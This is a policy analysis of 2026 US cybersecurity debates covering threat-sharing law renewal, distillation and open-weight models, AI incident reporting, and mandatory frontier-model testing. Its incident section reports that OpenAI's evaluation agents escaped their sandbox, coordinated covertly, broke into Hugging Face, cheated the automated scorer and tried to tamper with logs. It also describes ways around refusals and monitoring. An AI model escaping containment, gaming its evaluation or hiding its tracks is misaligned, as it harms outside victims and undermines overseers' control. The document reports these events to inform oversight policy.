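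The lapses were a poor test of the act's importance. One lasted six weeks and the other a few days, and companies with established arrangements could reasonably expect Congress to restore their protection, as it did. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Those organisations could include AI developers, who are fairly new to sharing threat information. Wiley Rein credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and passed information to 80 other countries. The firm advises businesses that benefit from the act, and nobody knows how much of this cooperation would have happened without the act.

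Daniel also described problems that renewal would not fix. CISA was sending fewer alerts, and NIST was adding explanatory detail to only some reports of software flaws. He blamed both on staff and budget cuts.

### The dispute in the Senate

Long-term renewal has supporters in both parties. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to extend the act through 2035 with some changes. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has two bipartisan bills that would extend it through the 2035 fiscal year, one of them without changes. Garbarino's bill and the other Peters bill would also rename the act, which would stop people from confusing it with the agency.

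Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked all of these. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul has been angry about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters has accused him of conflating the act with the agency. The act deals with data about cyberattacks, so letting it expire would not stop officials from contacting social media companies about posts. Paul's amendment might still be worth passing, and Congress could consider it separately, but he has more leverage if he ties it to a law that businesses want.

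Daniel suggested renewing the act unchanged for a medium term, to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thought its current definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wanted them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission.

The House has tried to renew and update the act together through the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the version it passed would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to stay able to share threat data in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The government would also have to offer technical help to organisations that use the data. This comes closest to what both Thanedar and Graham wanted, since it combines long-term protection with duties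 on the government.

On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the armed services committees to keep the section in the final bill. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version, after a procedural vote failed in July over Iran and the size of the defence budget. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the whole bill's future uncertain two weeks after the election.

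In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire on the 11th. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026) reported that Congress had not passed any of its 12 annual spending bills by the end of November, and that the parties were arguing over money for the war with Iran. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, another temporary funding law looked inevitable. The White House had suggested one that would run to 31 March, while the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February. Such a law would extend the act only if Congress included a provision to do so, as it did the last time.

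Tatyana Bolton, whose industry group represents companies that secure industrial equipment, is due to testify to the House on 10 December, the day before the act expires. After attacks on water systems in several states in July, she said that Congress could "no longer keep doing minor extensions". The election may help her more than the hearing, because Paul loses his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, and with it his power to keep a renewal bill off the committee's agenda. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, has co-sponsored his bill to renew the act unchanged.

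## Open-weight models, distillation and export controls

Foreign developers can acquire the abilities of American models through distillation attacks, which Michael Daniel wanted the information-sharing act to mention. Some witnesses asked Congress to obstruct such methods and to keep advanced chips away from China. Jack Cable thought attempts to restrict capability would mostly fail, and asked the government to support American open-weight models instead.

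Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run and change it on their own computers. Customers of a closed model such as Claude send their requests through systems the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Open-weight models resemble open-source software but are much harder to inspect. A programmer can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that reveal very little to a reader.

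### How distillation works

In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, a company that wants a better coding model might send the teacher a few hundred thousand programming problems, then train its own model to produce similar answers. The company never sees the teacher's weights, but it gets worked examples that human experts would take years to write. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is called *adversarial* when someone does it at industrial scale against the provider's terms.

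Chris Meserole told the House in June 2026 that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Many of those safeguards are outside the model, in software that screens requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, so the student cannot learn them from the teacher's answers. The teacher may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests, but a distiller can delete the refusals from the student's training data.

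Meserole warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to catch up, and that hackers working for their governments could then use the resulting models against the United States. He also warned that if the rivals published the models, criminals everywhere could use them without safeguards. He concluded that efforts to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective" without action against adversarial distillation.

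That claim is too strong, because a patch stops attacks on a flaw whichever model found it, and Sandra Joyce told the same hearing that attackers already do well with weaker models and a good harness. Distillation more plausibly shortens the time defenders have before attackers get abilities like those of today's best models. Meserole himself made only a modest request, writing in a footnote to his call for legal guidance on information sharing that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

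He supported his account of distillation with publications by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all members of his forum. These companies have the account records that would show distillation, but they also compete with the cheaper models they complain about. Members of Congress had taken up the issue well before June. At a 2025 House hearing on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one speaker cited reports that it had distilled OpenAI's models as proof that China still relied on American innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said much the same at a hearing on 16 April 2026. Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* reported that witnesses that day were more concerned with "more obvious problems".

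### The argument over chips

Chips came up at the December 2025 hearing because President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Representative Thanedar called the decision "extremely shocking". Representative Magaziner, who identified the chip as Nvidia's H200, asked whether any witness or colleague wanted to defend the sale, and nobody did.

Logan Graham of Anthropic gave the fullest argument against such sales. In his statement, printed by the House Homeland Security Committee, he said that Chinese spies had used Claude because the best models were American, which he attributed to export controls. Since the spies had to work through Anthropic's systems, the company could detect them and ban their accounts. With enough advanced chips, he warned, Chinese developers could train models that matched or surpassed American ones, and "we simply won't see the attacks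 coming". He wanted to restrict exports of both the chips and the tools for making them. Michael Coates shared Magaziner's concern because American companies can put safeguards only into models they control.

Representative Ogles was more cautious, saying the question of chips called for a pause to decide what to share and what to hold back, but that a public hearing was probably the wrong place to discuss it. He also wanted other countries to depend on American technology. Royal Hansen of Google had made a similar point with a story about Ukrainian grain, which could not go straight to Poland by rail because the Soviet-era tracks had a different gauge. Hansen wanted American technology to be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century". He wasn't arguing for chip sales to China, but his point helps explain why open-weight models matter. Much of the world may adopt the Chinese standard if Chinese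 companies give away good models while American companies charge for theirs.

### Cable's third recommendation

Meserole saw distillation as a leak that someone should try to stop, while Cable took it as a sign that open-weight models would inevitably spread. Cable told the June hearing that trying to restrict what models can do is "generally futile". He thought the best protection was to build software that resists whole classes of attack, whatever model the attacker has.

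His third recommendation, after guardrails for coding agents and money for open-source software, was that the government help develop American open-weight models. He said these models cost less and users can host them without depending on a provider. Users can also *fine-tune* them, or train them further on a particular task, and in some cases a fine-tuned model outperforms closed ones. He told Congress that no frontier open-weight model came from the United States. Meta and OpenAI had published models, but these soon became outdated. He considered two non-profit projects promising, Marin and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. He had asked for billions for open-source software but named no sum for open-weight models.

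Another speaker in June feared that developers around the world would build on Chinese models by default. According to Hendrix's transcript, the speaker warned that these models came with "embedded censorship, uncertain security" and abilities distilled from American laboratories. Coates had offered some evidence on security in December, citing a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model wrote more vulnerable code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects unwelcome to the Chinese Communist Party. He acknowledged that this might be an unintended effect of the training data. He wanted software contracts to disclose which AI models a product uses and where they come from, so that buyers would at least know to check the code.

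### Gorman's rules for Chinese models

Lindsay Gorman, who had advised the Biden White House on technology strategy, tried to combine restriction with competition in her testimony of 22 July 2026 (Gorman, 2026, *Testimony of Lindsay Gorman*). She warned that some American start-ups were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, and that other countries in particular could come to depend on Chinese AI infrastructure. She compared today's models to the internet's basic protocols, which grew out of Pentagon-funded research. American companies had made fortunes building proprietary products on those open protocols.

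She proposed three levels of restriction, according to how sensitive the user's work is:

| User | Proposed treatment of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Federal and state government, and contractors on government work | A ban |
| Companies with valuable technology, such as telecommunications, quantum computing, drugs and robotics | Tax credits and faster security reviews for those that choose alternatives |
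| Companies in less sensitive fields | Federal guidelines on hosting, testing and access to data |

Gorman wanted the Commerce Department to write security standards for open-weight models. Independent evaluators would test popular models, with the aim of setting mandatory standards for models that the main American cloud companies host. The Federal Trade Commission, NIST and the FBI would also analyse Chinese models and brief universities on the risks.

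These measures would protect people who use Chinese models but do little to stop people who use them for attacks. A hacker can download the weights and run them at home, where no cloud company's standards apply. The risk of Chinese access to users' data comes mainly from apps and online services, because a company that hosts the weights itself sends no data back to the developer. Gorman's guidelines on hosting could treat self-hosted models differently from those services, while her ban for government would cover both.

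Like Cable, she wanted public support for American alternatives. She asked for computing time for universities and non-profits that develop open models, incentives for low-cost American competitors, and an explicit place for open-weight models in the government's AI export programme. If start-ups choose on price, a cheap American model will probably win over more of them than a guideline would.

### How far behind the open models are

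Cable put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, citing a coding benchmark. In April, Mahmood's *Congressional Testimony* (2026) had cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Neither figure measures hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

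AISI gave two Chinese models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
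| 32-step range | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one range run | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) | $1.19 |

AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few of them, and they lack the alarms and human defenders of a well-protected network. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

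The results weaken Graham's argument that export controls force spies to use American systems. The campaign he described took place in September 2025. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which got as far on the 32-step range as a Claude model released two months after the campaign. A group that ran GLM-5.2 privately would leave no trace in Anthropic's logs. Graham could fairly reply that Chinese developers would have reached this level sooner with more chips.

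However, a lag of four to seven months measures the age of the closed model that an open one matches, and does not predict when open models will match today's best. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI could not say whether open models would repeat them. It then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one test, which used 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, K3 could not manage the hardest levels of exploitation.

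The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. This is plausible because a distiller can copy only the answers it can get, and American developers limit who can use their models for advanced hacking. If so, restricting access may achieve more than Cable's phrase "generally futile" implies, at least for a while.

### Whether the lag gives defenders useful time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. At the usual lag of four to seven months, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. By 2 November, software maintainers were known to have patched only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. Four to seven months was far too little time for open-source projects with few maintainers.

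Organisations that only need to install patches are better placed to benefit from a delay. Coates cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of a known flaw in about five days. A few extra months would help a hospital a good deal if the patch already existed and someone there installed it. Delay is therefore useful mostly to organisations with staff who can use the time. Cable's argument for secure software still applies to everyone else, and AISI also points organisations towards basic security and AI-enhanced defences.

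### Safeguards after publication

Developers lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights. They cannot monitor how people use private copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers rarely needed to undo it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing.

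An American open-weight model would have the same weakness, which Cable did not discuss in his written testimony. A model that only matched the Chinese ones would give attackers little they could not already download. But Cable asked for *frontier* open-weight models, and a model that equalled the best closed ones at hacking would end the delay that AISI considers useful. Congress could avoid much of this conflict by funding models that are cheap and good at ordinary work, and by having officials test their hacking abilities before publication. Such models would give most start-ups what they need without matching Mythos.

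### The House investigation and the bills

Moolenaar and Representative Garbarino announced a joint investigation of Chinese models at the end of April 2026. Lokmat Times' *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the models' developers. *US Lawmakers Scrutinize Growing Adoption of Chinese AI Models by Enterprises* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that their committees also asked American companies, including the coding-tool maker Cursor and the rental site Airbnb, about their use of Chinese models.

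By 31 July the investigation covered how the developers had trained their models, whether they had used unauthorised distillation, and how other companies repackage the models. It also covered whether the United States had an adequate strategy for open-weight models, so that defenders would not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks Posed by PRC* (2026)). Cable had argued much the same to Garbarino's committee in June, but the investigation began five weeks before he testified. The investigation can produce evidence for a bill, but it does not itself restrict distillation or fund a model.

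In April, before the June hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also approved a bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as part of a package on export controls. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, the bill would set up a process for the government to deter model theft. After that vote, it still needed to pass both chambers before this Congress ends in January 2027. Even if enacted, it would work best against companies the government can identify. Distillers can spread their requests over many accounts, as the spies who used Claude did, so officials would depend on developers to detect them.

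Graham's request on chips went against a decision the president had just made. Others continued to press the point in 2026. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argued in June that export controls were important to preserving America's advantages over China. He had handled technology policy on the National Security Council, so the concern was not limited to Democrats. The Coalition for a Prosperous America said the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill pending in April, would need help from allies such as Japan, South Korea and the European Union to work.

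When Cable asked for more federal support for open models, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia were already backing the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science project (OMAI), through which the Allen Institute develops fully open models. Cable called it a step in the right direction. But OMAI is meant for scientists, and a start-up choosing between Kimi and an American model may not find what it needs there. In July, Gorman asked for two other measures that were still lacking: a statute to back the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, and an explicit provision for open-weight models in the export programme.

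## Reporting of AI security incidents

Developers can also lose track of models whose weights they have never published. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not work out that the agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. No general federal rule required either company to tell the government. Chris Painter of METR asked the Senate that September for much more disclosure of such incidents. In December, Nicholas Leiserson described to the House what was being lost because a 2022 reporting law was still not in operation.

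### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether AI agents can find software flaws and exploit them. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents left messages for one another on an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages, then exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet.

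OpenAI's agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. They got in by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login details that some of its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of source code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Painter told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

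| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the evaluation; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the package server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations |
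| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert shows OpenAI that agents are active in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

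OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July its security leaders knew that agents had taken over a server, but they did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. They fixed the server and let the evaluations resume.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

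### What Painter told the Senate

METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that, within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the results, and some tried to tamper with logs. Painter told senators that the Hugging Face attack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". An incident report listing only the outside computers the agents had entered would therefore have left out most of what METR thought important.

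He also explained why people had not monitored the agents directly. Agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and they are often too fast and too numerous for people to supervise in detail. Companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in a week. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, and would not cover the agents' private reasoning. METR also had to use AI. Readers quoting its report in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noted that the model use for the analysis cost about $400,000 at list prices. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. In one case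 the analysing agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

Painter asked the federal government and AI companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. Outsiders need the first two to interpret the third, because a report that agents escaped a sandbox means little to someone who does not know how strong the sandbox was or how capable the agents were. He gave the Hugging Face case as an example that other developers and their potential victims could learn from if they had the details. More generally, Painter (2026) wrote in his statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers should have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed".

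METR had described a more specific procedure shortly after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, to find out what drove the agents to misbehave and how their training and working conditions had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR does this kind of work, so it would gain some influence from such a system. But it had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers, which is good evidence that companies would have many incidents to log.

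The investigation of the break-in shows how much a company can control when disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the decisions to let the evaluation continue and then to resume testing. The public knows about those decisions because OpenAI described them in its report.

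Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chaired the September hearing, had already complained about the "limited information" OpenAI had released. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reported that he wrote to Altman that month and demanded answers by 1 October. Such a letter can extract details only about an incident that is already public, and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies had kept many others to themselves. Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

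### CIRCIA and the two state laws

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a general federal reporting duty. It will require companies in critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Companies must update their reports if important new facts emerge. If CISA thinks a company has failed to report, it can demand information and follow up with a subpoena.

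None of this binds anyone until CISA issues a final regulation defining which companies and incidents the law covers. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to more than 316,000 organisations, which many in industry thought far too broad. The final text was due in October 2025, but CISA moved its target to May 2026. On 2 December 2026, Leiserson was still describing what would happen without the law. According to White, he said private-sector incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way", meaning that officials would get a narrow view of some incidents and never see the whole pattern, because one victim might tell the FBI, another its own regulator and a third nobody.

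CIRCIA also places the reporting duty on victims. It covers attacks on a company's own systems and creates no separate duty for a developer whose model attacked someone else. Two states have passed laws that address developers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. A developer of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

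- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

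New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and they will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a wider range of events, including a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act largely into line with California's definitions.

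The European Union also has an incident-reporting requirement, under which OpenAI has already reported a different incident involving a German wiki. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* pointed out.

### Whether the break-in was reportable

Hugging Face would have had the clearest duty to report under CIRCIA. An intruder ran code on its production servers and took private data, which would very likely count as a substantial incident. Hugging Face would probably be a covered company, although that depends on its size and on the final regulation. It knew of the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, so its report would have been due by 19 July. The report would have described the attacker as unknown, and Hugging Face would have had to update it once OpenAI called.

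OpenAI would have had no duty under CIRCIA to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, but it might have had to report what they did to its own systems. On 5 July its responders found unauthorised accounts and an administrator-level takeover of the package server. If the law treats that as a substantial incident, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face break-in began. OpenAI could have argued that its own software, running its own test, cannot be an intruder. The law excludes hacking that a system's owner has asked for in good faith, such as a security test. But OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the test targets, not the package server, so the exclusion fits poorly.

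An early report would not necessarily have stopped the attack. OpenAI had already taken the server offline and told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. CISA staff would probably not have guessed from a report that agents would get out again through a different flaw. Reports might have helped more after the attack. On 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings, Hugging Face mentioned that the name of OpenAI's package server had come up in its investigation. An agency with reports from both companies could have made that connection several days earlier if someone there had read both. The companies could already have shared such details with legal protection under the 2015 information-sharing act, but they were not required to.

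California's law was in force in July, but it is hard to say whether it covered the break-in. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception of the developer. There is a good case that it does. Agents got around network controls, tried to interfere with logs and disguised how they had completed their tasks. ExploitGym tests hacking, so it was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so it is difficult to claim that the risk had not increased.

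OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company. METR's report gives this some support, since it found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by people. But the argument is weaker than it seems, because a developer's scorer and logs are part of how it monitors its models. OpenAI could argue more strongly that a break-in at a website that hosts models falls far short of a catastrophe, though a cautious lawyer would still have advised the company to report the incident.

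The deadline depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If it did so on 5 July, when it found the takeover of the server, the deadline is 20 July. If the discovery date is 20 July, the deadline is 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. Using the earlier discovery date would make it more likely that incidents are reported before outsiders are hurt. But OpenAI's security leaders had less evidence of deception on 5 July, so 20 July is the more natural reading of the discovery date.

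| Law | Who would report, and to whom | Time allowed | Deadline for the July break-in | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Hugging Face, to CISA | 72 hours | 19 July at the latest | No |
| SB 53 | OpenAI, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August, if the incident qualified | Yes |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI, to New York's new office | 72 hours | 23 July, if the incident qualified | No |

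New York's deadline would also have fallen after OpenAI's announcement, so in this incident none of the laws would clearly have brought news of OpenAI's role sooner than the company's voluntary disclosure. A reporting duty matters more when a developer would prefer to stay silent, and in that case the uncertain definition in both state laws is a serious weakness. New York's original wording would have covered the break-in much more clearly, because the agents acted on their own initiative and OpenAI's controls failed.

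The two state laws would not give Painter what he asked for either. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report in July.

### The White House task force

On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote for the second time in two months to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force. They called for strong security standards for autonomous AI agents and faster deployment of defensive AI, and told him that the country could not rely on individual companies to solve a problem that "spans the entire digital economy", according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They were still asking, which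 suggests that the task force had not yet produced standards that satisfied them.

A security standard would set out how companies must run agents, for example which networks an agent may reach. An incident standard would define which events count as incidents, what a report must contain and when it is due. The senators' examples show a need for both. In one, a test by the Canadian AI company Cohere, a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. Cohere itself reported the attempt, though neither CIRCIA nor the two state laws would clearly have required it to.

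Their letter came during a week of outages that halted air travel and disrupted some banking services at JPMorgan Chase. The country's top homeland security official attributed the recent outages to ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. Reporting rules would only partly help establish whether an outage was caused by an attack, because a bank that blames its own software would have no security incident to report. The task force could ask companies to use a common form, or tell agencies to share the reports they receive, but it would need a statute to make private developers file reports.

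### Duplicate reports, lawsuits and help for attackers

Representative Eric Burlison argued against new rules at the December hearing. He said the country already has laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers, and he wanted to know where they were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones that might duplicate them. Reporting is a fairly clear gap, because those laws punish an intruder but do not require the victim or the developer to tell anyone about the intrusion.

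Duplication is a fairer complaint about the reporting laws. By January 2027, a developer could have to report one incident to California and New York on different deadlines, and later to CISA as well. Filing these reports would take time while its engineers are trying to contain the damage. Two of the laws partly address this. CIRCIA lets CISA accept a substantially similar report already filed with another federal agency, once the two agencies have an agreement to share it. SB 53 allows California to let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own. A single federal duty for AI developers might therefore reduce the paperwork, provided that New York accepted it too. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos made a similar request for operators, telling the Senate that they needed a clearer federal point of contact during an attack.

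Companies also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. The concern is reasonable, as an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in five weeks after the company published its technical report. Under CIRCIA, a plaintiff cannot use the report itself as evidence in court or get it through a public-records request, but can still prove the underlying facts some other way. This seems sensible, since the victim of an attack should not lose a claim because the company responsible reported it. California keeps reports out of public files but offers no comparable protection in court. It can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report.

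The public disclosure that Painter wants goes further and would have neither protection. Congress could partly fix this by extending CIRCIA's evidence rule to the public version of a report. Companies would then have less reason to let lawyers cut the details that make the report useful.

The last objection is that a detailed account of an attack can teach others to repeat it. The agencies that collect reports are also targets, as the breaches at the Treasury, the CIA and the FBI showed. But the information defenders need first, such as the flaw and the signs of an intrusion, can go to a few recipients immediately, and the public account can wait until there is a patch. OpenAI did roughly this when it told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the takeover, and published its technical report seven weeks later. The report withheld the name of one of the other companies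 whose service the agents had used.

Holding back technical details for a few weeks would not prevent the kind of disclosure Painter described. Outsiders don't need to know how to break into a server to learn that a safeguard failed, how long the failure lasted and who decided to continue the test.

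## Required testing and independent evaluation of frontier models

At the House Oversight hearing of 2 December 2026, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make AI companies test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, Johnson reported. Independent evaluators would get enough access to check that safeguards work and to monitor the pace of development inside the companies. Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies themselves", Plummer said. According to White, Plummer also called for legislation to increase protections for evaluators.

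Outside evaluators now usually work on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in but limited the investigation to one week. Evaluators without an invitation may have their accounts banned, because they have to ask a model to help with an attack to learn whether it will. The developer might also sue them for breach of its terms of service, or accuse them of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. A legal *safe harbour* would block such claims against researchers who follow agreed rules. Congress would have to decide how far it extends, such as whether it covers someone who publishes a way around a safeguard before the developer has fixed it.

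### Graham's and Meserole's requests

Logan Graham of Anthropic had asked for much less a year earlier. In a statement filed alongside Hansen's for the December 2025 hearing, he described how CAISI tests Claude models before release under voluntary agreements. He thought the government was well placed to run these tests because the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy know how adversaries might exploit a model, and much of that knowledge is sensitive. He said the tests also let Anthropic release models faster and with more confidence.

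He wanted Congress to establish CAISI by statute. He also favoured "light-touch guardrails" that would encourage the largest developers to disclose how they test for national security risks and what they find. In his statement, he did not propose compulsory tests or a right of access for private evaluators.

Anthropic has since moved much closer to Plummer's position. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that the company was showing lawmakers a draft that would require tests and independent evaluation. On 30 November, two days before Plummer testified, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says the outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent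 tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Anthropic could probably bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small competitor could, but the rules would constrain Anthropic too.

In June 2026, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum took no position on compulsory testing and was more concerned with the quality of the tests. He wrote that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which so many models score near the top that the results no longer distinguish them. CyBench had reached that point with Mythos, which completed every task. Meserole wanted harder tests based on what real attackers do, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and keeping access to the network afterwards.

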